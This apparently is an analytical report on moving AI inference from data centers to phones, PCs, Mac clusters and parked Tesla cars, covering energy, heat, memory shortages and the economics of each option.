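Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that the iPhone gets about seven times as much accuracy per watt as the Mac with Qwen3-4B at 4 bits. But their accuracy and power figures give 4.0 percentage points per watt for the phone and 0.19 for the Mac, a ratio of about 22 to 1. The Mac's reading of 240 watts is well above the 145-watt maximum that Apple gives for a similar model. At 145 watts, the phone's lead would be about 13 to 1. The phone's advantage in energy per query is much smaller, because it takes more than ten times as long to answer. It would use about 350 joules per query, and the Mac about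 510.

350 joules is about 0.1 watt-hours. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours, including energy for idle machines and cooling. The phone uses less than half as much energy, but its model is far weaker.

### Heat and battery under sustained load

A phone has no fan, so it loses heat only through its case, and it slows its chip down when it gets too hot. A test with a single question can miss this slowdown, so Tummalapalli and colleagues had each device write the same long essay 20 times, with one second between runs.

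The iPhone 16 Pro started at 40.5 tokens per second, had slowed markedly by the third essay, and ended at 23.7, a loss of 41.5 percent. The test took about 11 minutes and used 5 percent of the battery, so a full battery would last under four hours of continuous writing. iOS doesn't let apps measure power directly, so the battery percentage is only a rough measure of power use.

Qwen 2.5 at 4 bits takes up about 0.75 gigabytes, so a memory bandwidth of 60 gigabytes per second allows at most 80 tokens per second. The phone reached only half of that even when cool, and 30 percent when hot. A 4-billion-parameter model that also ran at 30 percent of its maximum speed would write 9 tokens per second. That is fast enough to read along with, but if the model first wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the user would wait more than nine minutes for the answer.

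The Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed less, from a peak of 12.2 tokens per second to about 10.4, and used 7 percent of its battery. But that run was done with the screen off and the prompt fed to the model in small pieces, because in earlier runs the phone had overheated and cut its graphics processor to its lowest speed. With these settings, it took about 90 seconds to read a 258-token prompt, which is too slow for a chat. The paper attributes this more to the software than to the chip.

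The study tested only one phone of each type, with one model and one prompt. It concludes that the iPhone suits 5 to 10 requests an hour but not an agent that makes more than 20. The lower rate is enough for how most people use a chatbot, but not for software that works in the background all day.

*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that a phone slowed by heat takes longer over each answer and may use more energy in total. The paper suggests that apps switch to a smaller model or write shorter answers once the phone gets hot.

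### The Galaxy S24 claim

Phone-chip makers often argue that phones use less energy than data centers. Qualcomm's *Shifting AI inference from the cloud to your phone* cites *A Case Study of Environmental Footprints for Generative AI Inference* (Pengfei Li, Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren, 2025), in which a Samsung Galaxy S24 used up to 95 percent less energy than Google Colab servers for the same queries and models. The savings ranged from 75 to 95 percent across six models, and the phone was slower with all six. The researchers worked in partnership with Qualcomm, whose chip is in the phone, according to Axios' *Moving AI compute to phones massively reduces power use, study finds* (2025).

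The servers were Google Colab machines with Nvidia A100 or L4 cards, and they most likely handled one request at a time. Colab rents a machine to one person at a time, so it doesn't combine requests from many users the way a commercial chatbot does. The researchers could have batched their own requests, but Qualcomm doesn't mention any batching and acknowledges that the study used "non-optimized cloud inference."

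A saving of 95 percent means the server used 20 times as much energy as the phone, and a saving of 75 percent means it used four times as much. In the Stanford test, batching 64 requests cut the energy per query on a B200 by a factor of 11 to 20, depending on the model. A similar cut on the Colab servers would eliminate most or all of the phone's largest advantage, and the server would use less energy than the phone where the phone's advantage was smallest. This is only a rough guide because the machines differ.

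In a newer study, *The Battery Price of edge AI*, Guégain and Coignion (2026) ran models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on a Pixel 8, an iPhone 14 and a server with an A100. They measured the iPhone's power draw with a sensor between the battery and the phone, which is more reliable than using the battery percentage. The server answered the prompts first one at a time and then in batches of 100.

| | Energy per token, relative to the batched server |
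|---|---|
| Server, batches of 100 | 1 |
| Phones, average | about 3 |
| Server, one prompt at a time | 5.4 |

The phones beat the server only when the server didn't batch requests, and then by a factor of about 1.8, far less than in the study that Qualcomm cites. The phones date from 2022 and 2023, so newer ones might do better, but the server's A100 is even older.

Phone owners bear part of the cost of running models on their phones, because every charge wears the battery a little. Guégain and Coignion attribute 88 to 90 percent of the phones' carbon footprint per token to manufacturing, assuming that a phone lasts as long as its battery, or 1,000 full charges.

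Ordinary use causes little battery wear. Twenty queries a day at 350 joules each would use about 1.9 watt-hours, or 15 percent of an iPhone 14's battery. Over a year, that adds up to 56 full charges out of the 1,000. Someone who made 200 queries a day would use more than half of the battery's rated life in a year.

### Why the NPU often sits idle

In the test by Tummalapalli and colleagues, both phones ran the model on their graphics processors, not their NPUs. The iPhone didn't use its NPU, which Apple calls the Neural Engine, because MLX, Apple's software library for running models, doesn't support it.

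Developers have had trouble using phone NPUs for years. Qualcomm, Apple, MediaTek and Google each have their own chip design and programming tools, so developers have had to adapt their apps to each chip separately. Android Authority's *It’s been 8 years of phone AI chips* describes how attempts to fix this failed. Google created a common interface for Android, called NNAPI, but its speed and reliability depended on the chip makers' drivers, and Google has since deprecated it. Samsung withdrew its own toolkit, and Google's toolkit for the chip in its Pixel phones is still experimental.

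Google currently offers LiteRT, software that picks the best available processor when an app runs and supports NPUs from Qualcomm and MediaTek. Android Authority still expects most third-party apps to rely on CPUs and GPUs, which are getting better at AI calculations.

Apple and Google also let apps use the phone's built-in model, which is simpler for developers than programming the NPU. Apple (2025) opened its model to developers through a software framework, and Google offers Gemini Nano through a similar interface. With either one, developers have to accept the model that the phone's maker chose.

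An app that brings its own model also needs memory for it. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes a quarter of an 8-gigabyte phone's memory, and two apps that each load one would take half. A shared built-in model avoids this duplication. In tests by Guégain and Coignion, Qwen3-4B at 6 bits couldn't finish an answer on the iPhone 14. Phone makers could add more memory, but a shortage has made it expensive.

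Leaving the NPU idle probably does little to slow the writing of answers, because the NPU would have to read the weights from the same memory as the graphics processor. It could help more with long prompts. The iPhone's graphics processor processed prompts at about 600 tokens per second with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a prompt of 3,000 tokens would take five seconds. At its full advertised speed, the NPU could do the arithmetic for that prompt in about a quarter of a second. No NPU reaches its advertised speed in practice, but even a fraction of it would shorten the wait.

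### How many phones can run a model

Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices in April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Google has put the number of active Android devices at about 3 billion, so fewer than 5 percent had access to the built-in model. Apple's announcement doesn't include a count for iPhones, but its built-in models require an iPhone 15 Pro or later. The share with access is probably higher among iPhones, because many Android phones are cheap and have little memory.

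More phones could run a small model installed by their owners than can run the built-in ones. The iPhone 14 is too old for Apple's built-in models, yet it ran 17 of the 18 model versions that Guégain and Coignion tried. These had 1 to 4 billion parameters, with 2 to 6 bits per weight. The number of phones that could help under a cap therefore depends heavily on how good the answers have to be.

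## Laptops and desktops: Copilot+ PCs and Macs

Laptops and desktops have far more memory than phones, so they can run larger models, and their fans let them run those models for longer. Microsoft gives the Copilot+ label to Windows PCs with a fast NPU. Apple's high-memory Macs have an NPU too, but they run language models mainly on the graphics processor, which shares a large pool of memory with the rest of the chip.

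### What each machine can run

A Copilot+ PC needs an NPU of at least 40 TOPS, 16 gigabytes of memory and 256 gigabytes of storage, according to Microsoft's *Minimum system requirements*. A later version of the page, quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft updates Windows 11 minimum processor requirements guidance for AI PC support*, keeps the 40-TOPS threshold. Microsoft specifies the type of memory but no minimum bandwidth. Recent laptops typically have around 130 gigabytes per second.

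Windows and a few open apps can easily take up half of the 16 gigabytes. The rest is enough for Qwen3-8B at 4 bits, which takes up 4 gigabytes, and barely enough for Qwen3-14B, which takes up 7. Qwen3-14B answered 60 percent of the queries correctly in the Stanford study, though quantization to 4 bits would perhaps lower that to 55 percent.

If Microsoft's threshold of 40 TOPS refers to non-sparse operations on 8-bit numbers, the NPU's TPP is 40 × 8, or 320. About 50 such PCs would match the TPP of one H100. A Mac's TPP is harder to calculate because Apple publishes little about its graphics processors. Tom's Hardware infers from an old Apple disclosure that the M4 Max has 5,120 arithmetic units. If each unit performs one multiplication and one addition per cycle, and the chip runs at 1.6 billion cycles per second, it reaches about 16.4 TFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 520.

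Apple's newer chips add circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in a language model. Apple (2026) claims that the M5 Max processes prompts up to 3.9 times as fast as the M4 Max. If its speed on 16-bit numbers rose by the same factor, its TPP would be about 1,000. The M5 Ultra has twice as many graphics cores, so its TPP would be about 2,000.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Largest practical model at 4 bits | Ceiling for that model | TPP |
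|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot+ PC, minimum | 16 GB | about 130 GB/s | Qwen3-14B (7 GB) | 19 tokens/s | 320 |
| Mac with M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | GPT-OSS-120B (60 GB) | 214 tokens/s | about 520 |
| Mac with M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | GPT-OSS-120B (60 GB) | 241 tokens/s | about 1,000 |
| Mac with M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | DeepSeek V3.1 (336 GB) | 65 tokens/s | about 2,000 |

GPT-OSS-120B has a high speed ceiling because it uses only about 5 billion of its weights per token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. Real speeds are much lower. In the oMLX results, an M4 Max ran GPT-OSS-120B at 75 tokens per second, about a third of the ceiling.

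By these estimates, the M4 Max has only 1.6 times the TPP of a minimum-spec Copilot+ PC, but it can hold a model eight times as large. An 80-TOPS NPU would not let the PC run anything bigger than Qwen3-14B, but another 16 gigabytes of memory would let it hold Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that takes up 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Because that model uses only about 3 billion weights per token, the PC could write up to 87 tokens per second. The M5 Max has about twice the M4 Max's TPP, but its maximum writing speed is only 12 percent higher.

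Some Windows PCs combine the two designs. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 has an NPU in the Copilot+ class, and Tom's Hardware lists it with 128 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 256 gigabytes per second. It can hold GPT-OSS-120B and generate at most about 100 tokens per second.

Gaming desktops usually have a separate graphics card with a small amount of its own fast memory. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices* that models often exceed this memory, so part of the model has to stay in the PC's slower main memory. This can slow the model severely. A model that has 70 billion weights and uses all of them for every token takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Suppose 20 gigabytes sit on a card that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second, and the other 15 sit in main memory that delivers 90 gigabytes per second. For each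 token, reading the card's share takes 20 milliseconds and reading the rest takes 167, so the PC writes about five tokens per second. If the whole model fit on the card, the PC could write about 29 tokens per second.

### Who buys AI PCs, and whether they use the NPU

Shipments of AI PCs have grown quickly. The label is looser than Copilot+ and usually covers any PC with an NPU. The market research firm Omdia (2026) reported that AI PCs made up 48.3 percent of the 18.8 million PCs shipped in the US in the second quarter of 2026, or about 9 million machines, and expected their share to exceed half in the third quarter. In India, shipments of AI-capable PCs rose 109.9 percent in a year, according to Financial Express' *PCs get an AI refresh as technology drives the next upgrade cycle*.

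These figures don't show that people want the NPU, since buyers of better laptops now get one whether or not they want it. A Dell executive told Financial Express that AI alone was not yet a reason to buy a PC, and the article instead cites performance, battery life, security and the replacement of old machines.

The first wave of AI devices "didn't shift much inference from the cloud," according to *Agents at the Edge*, a slide presentation by two analysts at IDC, another research firm (Mainelli and Ma, 2026). They write that software makers failed to adopt the NPU, the expected savings over cloud services did not appear, and cloud models remained far better. The presentation includes no measurements of how often people use their NPUs, so these claims rest on the analysts' judgment. But IDC sells research to the device industry and has little reason to play down that industry's products.

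Mainelli and Ma are more hopeful about agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. They expect devices to coordinate agents and pass heavy reasoning to the cloud, which they think will renew attention to graphics processors and main processors. Chip makers already rely on those parts. Intel, for example, demonstrated LFM2-24B-A2B, a model with 24 billion weights, on the graphics processor of one of its AI PC chips.

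### Dividing the work between laptop and cloud

Since most PCs can't match a cloud model, several companies propose using both. Intel's *On-Device-First Hybrid LLM Inference* summarizes one such design, which the company presented at an engineering conference in 2026. The PC keeps an encrypted index of a company's documents. When an employee asks a question, a small local model searches the index and tries to answer. If the local material isn't enough, the PC sends a minimal query to a cloud model and combines the result with what it found locally. The PC also condenses earlier conversation into a summary so that long tasks don't fill the memory with old tokens.

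Intel, which sells chips for AI PCs, claims that companies can often save more on cloud services than they spend on the PCs and the electricity to run them. Its summary gives no measured figure. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, also notes Intel's incentive and adds that local inference moves costs into hardware, memory, energy and management.

Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a similar system with Intel in June 2026. Starting in July, software would decide which parts of a task to run on the PC, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity announces hybrid AI system that decides what runs locally*. The Next Web's *Perplexity built an “air-traffic controller” that decides in real time* described the system as a way to reduce the cost of inference.

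Perplexity released Hybrid Compute on September 1, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*. Despite the announcement with Intel, it runs only on Macs with Apple chips, and only for paying subscribers. Every task starts in the cloud. According to MacStories, a small program on the Mac scans for sensitive information and, when it finds some, prompts the user to choose whether to process that part locally. The local options are Gemma 4 E4B and two versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Qwen models wouldn't fit on a Copilot+ PC with 16 gigabytes of memory.

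Android Authority expects Hybrid Compute to lower the cost of a task, because Perplexity doesn't charge for tokens that the Mac produces. The closest thing to a measured saving is still the 59 percent in the Stanford routing simulation, which came mostly from using smaller models.

Hybrid Compute also sorts work by privacy rather than by difficulty, the criterion the Stanford routers use. It therefore sends an easy question about a public topic to a large cloud model even if the Mac could answer it. A cap would give Perplexity a reason to send such questions to the local models, which would already be on its customers' machines.

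### One model on several machines

A household or office can also combine its computers to run a model that is too large for any one of them. The simplest method divides the model by layers, the stages that each token passes through in order. With four machines, for example, the first holds the first quarter of the layers and passes its result to the second. For a single user, only one machine works at a time, so the four generate text no faster than one machine with enough memory would, and each handover adds a delay.

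The other method cuts every layer into slices. All the machines read their slices at the same time, so four machines could generate text up to four times as fast as one. But they have to combine their partial results, usually twice per layer, before they can continue.

Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so each token requires about 188 exchanges. Each exchange carries only about 8 kilobytes, so the delay before the data arrives matters more than the capacity of the cable. If each exchange takes 300 microseconds, the exchanges alone take 56 milliseconds per token and limit the group to 18 tokens per second. At 50 microseconds, the limit rises to 106 tokens per second. Over Wi-Fi, with a delay of perhaps 2 milliseconds, the limit falls below 3.

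Those first two delays come from a December 2025 test in which Geerling connected four M3 Ultra Macs with Thunderbolt 5 cables (*1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, 2025). A new feature let each Mac access the others' memory directly, which cut the delay from 300 millionths of a second to under 50. With Exo, software that uses this feature, the four Macs ran Qwen3-235B at 32 tokens per second. Adding Macs increased the speed with Exo but reduced it with llama.cpp, which divides the model by layers and doesn't use the feature.

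The 32 tokens per second is less than a single M3 Ultra could theoretically generate. Its memory delivers 819 gigabytes per second, which limits it to 37 tokens per second with the model at 8 bits and 74 at 4 bits. The cables carried 50 to 60 gigabits per second, or about 7 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the chip's memory bandwidth. Cable speed matters more when the machines process a prompt. For a 3,000-token prompt, they would exchange about 4.6 gigabytes, which would take about 0.7 seconds.

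The main benefit of a cluster is that it can hold larger models. Geerling also ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights that takes up more than 600 gigabytes, at around 30 tokens per second. No single Mac could hold it. But the four machines cost nearly $40,000, and the software, some of it pre-release, often crashed. Each Mac also needed a cable to every other Mac, because Geerling couldn't find a Thunderbolt 5 switch to connect them. Apple, which lent the machines for the test, now claims that four of its newer Macs run up to three times as fast as one.

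Most offices would get more from sending each request to one idle PC. The machines then exchange only the request and the answer, so an ordinary network is fast enough. NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026) announces PAIR, a tool that distributes inference across the PCs on a local network, apparently by sending each request to a single PC.

### The memory shortage

AI has made memory scarce. PCs and phones use DRAM, the chips that hold data while a program runs. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. The same few companies make both. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

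These companies have given priority to HBM, which leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM (ITHome, *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, 2026). HBM is only part of the problem, because data centers also buy ordinary DRAM for their servers, and TrendForce attributes the third quarter's price rise mainly to American cloud companies ordering more server DRAM modules.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that the price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 to $48 in a year. Each chip holds 2 gigabytes, so at those prices the 16 gigabytes in a basic Copilot+ PC would have gone from $70 to $384, and the 128 gigabytes in a large Mac from about $560 to $3,070. These figures are rough, because manufacturers negotiate their own prices and Macs use a different type of DRAM.

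DRAM revenue rose 369 percent over the same period, while shipments grew by only about 4 percent. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to fall by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. TrendForce instead expects shipments to keep growing as the makers expand their factories. It forecasts smaller price rises in each half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly forecasts together imply that prices will be 8 to 31 percent higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

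The shortage has already reduced what buyers can get:

- Apple cut the maximum memory of the M4 Max Mac Studio from 128 to 64 gigabytes, and buyers had to wait more than two months for one, according to Tom's Hardware. The smaller version could barely hold GPT-OSS-120B at 4 bits, with no room to run it. The new M5 Max version again goes up to 128 gigabytes.
- Some PC makers plan to use lower-grade memory chips and processors with fewer cores in 2027, according to UDN's *TrendForce：整機庫存堆高 部分PC OEM調整2027年記憶體採購策略*.
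- US shipments of PCs under $699 fell 6.5 percent in the second quarter, according to Omdia, while those above $1,500 rose 36.8 percent.

Worldwide PC shipments fell 20.1 percent in the third quarter, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). The research firm Gartner estimated a fall of nearly a quarter (Kobie, 2026, *Gartner*). Shipments fell partly because sellers had stocked up before prices rose, according to IDC's research director (Lilly, 2026, *PC Shipments Plunge 20% Amid Warning The Worst Is Yet To Come*).

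### If a cap freed memory for devices

If a cap led data centers to buy fewer accelerators, memory makers could shift capacity from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, and PCs with more memory would become cheaper.

Not building one Nvidia B200 accelerator might free enough memory production capacity to supply roughly four Macs with 128 gigabytes each or 36 laptops with 16. The B200 carries about 190 gigabytes of HBM, which by common industry estimates takes up about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The same capacity could therefore produce about 570 gigabytes for devices.

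In the Stanford measurements, one B200 did as much work as about 69 M4 Max Macs when running Qwen3-8B. If the 36 laptops were all as fast as an M4 Max and ran all day, they would replace about half of the B200. Copilot+ PCs have about a quarter of the M4 Max's bandwidth, so 36 of them would replace closer to an eighth. The country would still gain from using this capacity, but it would recover only a small part of the accelerator's output.

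The amount of memory production capacity freed also depends on whether the cap is global. If only one country limited its accelerators, memory makers could sell the HBM to data centers elsewhere, and device prices would hardly change.

Even a global cap might free less memory than expected, because it would encourage operators to seek more memory per accelerator. ITHome reports that Nvidia is considering 8 layers of DRAM per HBM stack for its Rubin Ultra accelerator instead of the planned 12. Each accelerator would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM could equip 50 percent more of them. If a cap limited the number of accelerators, Nvidia's customers couldn't buy those extra units. They would want as much memory as possible on each one they could buy, because more memory lets an accelerator serve more users at once.

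Data-center operators could also buy more server DRAM to store the key-value caches of earlier conversations, so that accelerators don't have to process the same prompts again. A cap that covers only accelerators wouldn't limit these purchases, so operators might keep competing with PC makers for ordinary DRAM.

However, even without a cap, high prices may bring some capacity back to ordinary DRAM. At $48 for 16 gigabits, DDR5 costs $3 per gigabit, the bottom of TrendForce's $3 to $5.50 range for the newest HBM in 2027. Since HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabit, a wafer of DDR5 would earn more at that price. Long-term contracts may prevent a quick switch, and UDN reports that memory makers still plan to cut PC supplies in 2027 because AI demand is steady. A global cap would give them less reason to make those cuts.

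A cap would also free up factory capacity for processors. TSMC makes both accelerators and many laptop chips, and the main piece of silicon in an H100 is about as large as four or five laptop processors. But more processors wouldn't help much while memory is scarce. Owners also tend to keep a PC for four or five years, so cheaper memory would take that long to reach most of them.

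## Cars: the proposal to run inference on parked Teslas

Cars with self-driving features have faster AI chips than most laptops, as well as their own cooling and a large battery, and they are parked most of the day. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has suggested several times that Tesla could use these idle chips to run AI models for paying customers.

### What Musk proposed

Musk raised the idea on Tesla's earnings call in April 2024. According to InsideEVs, he imagined a future fleet of 100 million Teslas with about a kilowatt of inference computing each, or 100 gigawatts in total, and compared it to Amazon's cloud business. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Car Computers Could Be Monetized In Other Ways* (2024) reports that Tesla executives saw an advantage in having power and cooling already spread across the fleet.

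Musk repeated the figures on the call of October 22, 2025, whose transcript appears in *Intel, Ford and Target rise premarket; Deckers slumps*. He joked that AI5, Tesla's next chip, might be too intelligent for a car, which could get bored, and said Tesla could use the bored cars as "a giant distributed inference fleet." He said the fleet might reach 100 million cars "at some point" and prefaced the figure of one kilowatt per car with "I don't know," so the 100-gigawatt total rests on two guesses about the future. Tesla had announced no timetable or terms for owners, according to Particle.news' *Musk Pitches Tesla Fleet as Distributed AI Network*.

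Tesla has delivered just over 10 million cars in its history, including 486,532 in the third quarter of 2026 (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). At that quarter's pace, reaching 100 million would take about 46 more years, and many of today's cars would be scrap by then.

The kilowatt figure also looks doubtful. In 2024 Musk hoped to have the next chip, AI5, in cars by the end of 2025. On November 22, 2026, he wrote that AI5 would go to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that "cars will remain at AI4," according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving*. Tesla says AI5 has about ten times AI4's computing power, according to *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026). Unless Musk changes his mind again, any fleet would have to use the slower AI4.

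### Serving the owner or serving an operator

A self-driving car runs its AI model in the car the whole time it drives, because the model has to react within a fraction of a second, even where there is no phone signal. Data centers never did this work, so putting self-driving software in every car in a country would not free any accelerators.

A parked car could also run models for its owner. Tesla and xAI, Musk's AI company, are developing Digital Optimus, software that operates a computer to do office work. In March 2026 Musk said it works in all cars with AI4, "so your car can do office work for you when not driving," according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says Digital Optimus Works On All Tesla Cars*. Such a car would reduce the load on data centers as a laptop does, but only partly, because Digital Optimus passes heavier tasks to xAI's Nvidia servers, according to the enthusiast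 site TeslaMagz. Teslarati reported that Musk expected a release around September 2026, but it isn't clear whether owners have received it.

Under the fleet proposal, Tesla would act as an operator, sending strangers' requests to whichever cars are free and charging for the answers. One owner makes a limited number of requests a day, but an operator could keep a car busy for as long as it is available. It could also batch requests, which greatly affects how many cars it takes to replace an accelerator.

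### One car computer in H100-equivalents

Nvidia publishes more about its car computers than Tesla does. For DRIVE Thor, its current model, NVIDIA lists up to 1,000 TOPS on 8-bit numbers, 64 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second. It doesn't mark the speed as sparse or non-sparse, but its figures for a closely related robot module give a strong hint. NVIDIA lists that module at 1,035 TOPS sparse and 517 non-sparse at 8 bits. The car's 1,000 TOPS matches the sparse figure, so its non-sparse speed is probably about 500:

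500 × 8 = 4,000 TPP, or 4.0 cars per H100

With the advertised figure, the result is twice as favorable to the car:

1,000 × 8 = 8,000 TPP, or 2.0 cars per H100

Some Chinese carmakers put several such chips in one car. NIO has sold models with four of Nvidia's older Orin chips, which Nvidia rates at 254 TOPS each. XPeng has advertised more than 2,200 TOPS for three chips of its own design in the top version of its G7. XPeng already licenses its driving and cockpit technology to Volkswagen and wants to license it to more carmakers, according to *XPeng shops its self-driving tech to automakers* (Lambert, 2026).

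| Car computer | Advertised TOPS | Cars per H100 if the figure is non-sparse | Cars per H100 if it is sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DRIVE Thor | 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| NIO, four Orin chips | 1,016 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| XPeng, three Turing chips | 2,200 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

If XPeng's figure refers to non-sparse 8-bit operations, a single family car exceeds one H100-equivalent.

The performance of Tesla's AI4 computer is harder to determine. TeslaMagz puts it at 100 to 150 TOPS, in which case 13 to 20 cars would match one H100. This seems low, since Tesla advertised 144 TOPS for the previous generation, Hardware 3. The figure may cover only one of the computer's two chips. If so, 7 to 10 cars would match an H100.

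As with phones and laptops, TPP overstates how well the car's chip compares with a data-center chip at inference. Thor has a quarter of the H100's TPP but only a twelfth of its memory bandwidth. When it runs Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits for one user, it can generate at most 68 tokens per second. With 100 simultaneous conversations of 2,000 tokens each, it has to read 4 gigabytes of weights and about 26 gigabytes of cache to generate one token for each conversation. It can do that about nine times per second, for a total of about 910 tokens.

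An H100 running the same 4-bit model for 100 users could generate about 11,200 tokens per second. Matching that would take about 12 Thor cars if each served a full batch of 100 users, with each user getting about nine tokens per second. It would take more than 160 cars if each handled one request at a time.

Actual speeds are lower. On the robot module, which has the same bandwidth, NVIDIA measured 151 tokens per second for Llama-3.1-8B with up to eight requests at once. It measured 226 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, but only 12.6 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

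A car's memory limits which models it can run. On the 2025 call, Musk said that xAI's Grok could not possibly fit in a car, and that Tesla's own models were perhaps 5 to 10 percent of its size, according to the transcript. Teslarati reports that Tesla has discussed an interim version of AI4 with more memory, which suggests that the current amount is tight. The car also has to be ready when its owner returns, so it must either keep the driving software in memory or reload it before setting off.

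### How many cars, and for how many hours

About 5 million Teslas might have AI4. Musk said in April 2024 that all new Teslas had it, and at around 450,000 deliveries a quarter, Tesla would have sold about 4.5 million cars since then. Earlier cars with AI4 might make up the rest. Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many cars have AI4.

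Most cars are parked for more than 20 hours a day, but a parked car without a charger would have to run the models from its battery. The useful hours are those when the car is plugged in, mostly at night and at homes with a driveway or garage. Suppose half of the owners can plug in at home for ten hours a night, and one in five of them agrees to take part. The average number of cars available would be:

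5,000,000 × 0.5 × 10/24 × 0.2 = about 208,000

At 7 to 20 cars per H100, this comes to about 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents by TPP, spread across every country where Tesla sells cars. A single large AI data center can hold more than that. The shares are assumptions, and good pay might persuade many more owners to join, but even if every owner agreed, the total would be only five times as high.

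EVXL's *Tesla's Parked Fleet as Global AI Network* (2025) raises bandwidth as an obstacle. An ordinary home connection is enough for text, because a 2,000-token prompt is only about 8 kilobytes, but video would be much harder to handle. The model is a download of several gigabytes, which the car needs only once.

The connection is too slow to split each layer of a large model across many cars. With a delay of 20 milliseconds per exchange, the 188 exchanges that Qwen3-235B needs for each token would take nearly four seconds. Giving each car whole layers would be faster, but one owner driving off would interrupt everybody's answers. In practice, each car would need to hold a complete model.

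### Electricity, wear and pay

Most criticism of the proposal mentions battery wear, including EVXL's and Autoblog's *Elon Musk Wants Parked Teslas to Power a Global AI Network* (2025). Inference should add little wear while the car is plugged in, because the charger can power the computer. On battery power, a 350-watt system (NVIDIA's figure for its DRIVE Thor kit) would use 3.5 kilowatt-hours in ten hours, about 5 percent of a 75-kilowatt-hour battery. Doing this every night for a year would add up to 17 full charges, compared with roughly 45 for 12,000 miles of driving.

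Wear on the computer may be a bigger concern. Someone who drives an hour a day uses it for about 365 hours a year, and running inference for ten hours a night would add 3,650. If it fails, the car loses its driver-assistance features, so owners would want to know who pays for the repair. TeslaMagz reports that Musk priced an AI4 chip at around $650. Teslarati reports that he has since said the AI4 computer's cost has roughly doubled because of component prices.

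Owners would also pay for the electricity unless Tesla reimbursed them. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, running the 350-watt system for ten hours would cost $0.53. At Musk's figure of one kilowatt, ten hours a night would cost $1.50, or $45 a month.

The nearest existing market is for renting idle gaming PCs. Salad, a company in Utah, has more than 60,000 consumer graphics cards active on its network each day and charges customers from $0.02 per hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. At that price, ten hours would bring in $0.20 before Salad's cut, which is less than half the cost of the car's electricity. In 2021, when Salad's network mined cryptocurrency, Tom's Hardware estimated that PC owners received about 14 percent of the revenue. A cap on data-center chips would presumably raise the price of inference, and the owner's share could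 then cover the electricity and some of the wear.

Tesla also expects to let the first owners earn money from their idle cars by sending them out as robotaxis, probably from the second quarter of 2027, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*. A car can't run inference and work as a taxi at the same time, but demand for taxis is low at night, when most cars are plugged in.

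### Strangers' requests in a private garage

The owner of a parked Tesla could open its computer and try to read the requests it is processing, whereas a data-center operator controls who can touch its machines. Encryption protects a request on its way to the car, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt the text before a model can process it. Some data-center accelerators can shield data even from the people who run the machine, but Tesla hasn't said whether AI4 can.

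The PC-rental startups focus on the opposite danger, that a stranger's job could harm the owner's machine. Tom's Hardware reports that they run each job in an isolated environment with limits on memory, storage and network access. A car would need this protection even more because the same computer controls its steering and brakes.

The operator also has to verify that the work was done correctly. FAR Labs, one of the startups, checks that its nodes process requests and return accurate results, according to HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI*. Cheating is a concern where networks pay for computing. Tom's Hardware cites a preprint's allegation that one such network, Pearl, ran the equivalent of 320,000 graphics cards on random arithmetic with no useful output. Checking would be easier for Tesla because it writes the cars' software, though an owner could still tamper with the hardware.

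### Work that suits parked cars

These conditions favor short jobs that a small model can do, that aren't urgent and that involve no private data. An operator could have cars classify public web pages, translate old documents, transcribe public recordings or generate training examples for other models. If an owner drives away, the operator sends the unfinished job to another car and loses a few seconds of work. It can also occasionally give the same job to two cars and compare the results.

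A live chatbot would be harder to run on parked cars. The operator would need spare cars ready to take over when one leaves, and users would have to accept that strangers' cars process their questions. Each replacement car would also have to rebuild the cache, which takes more computation the longer the conversation is.

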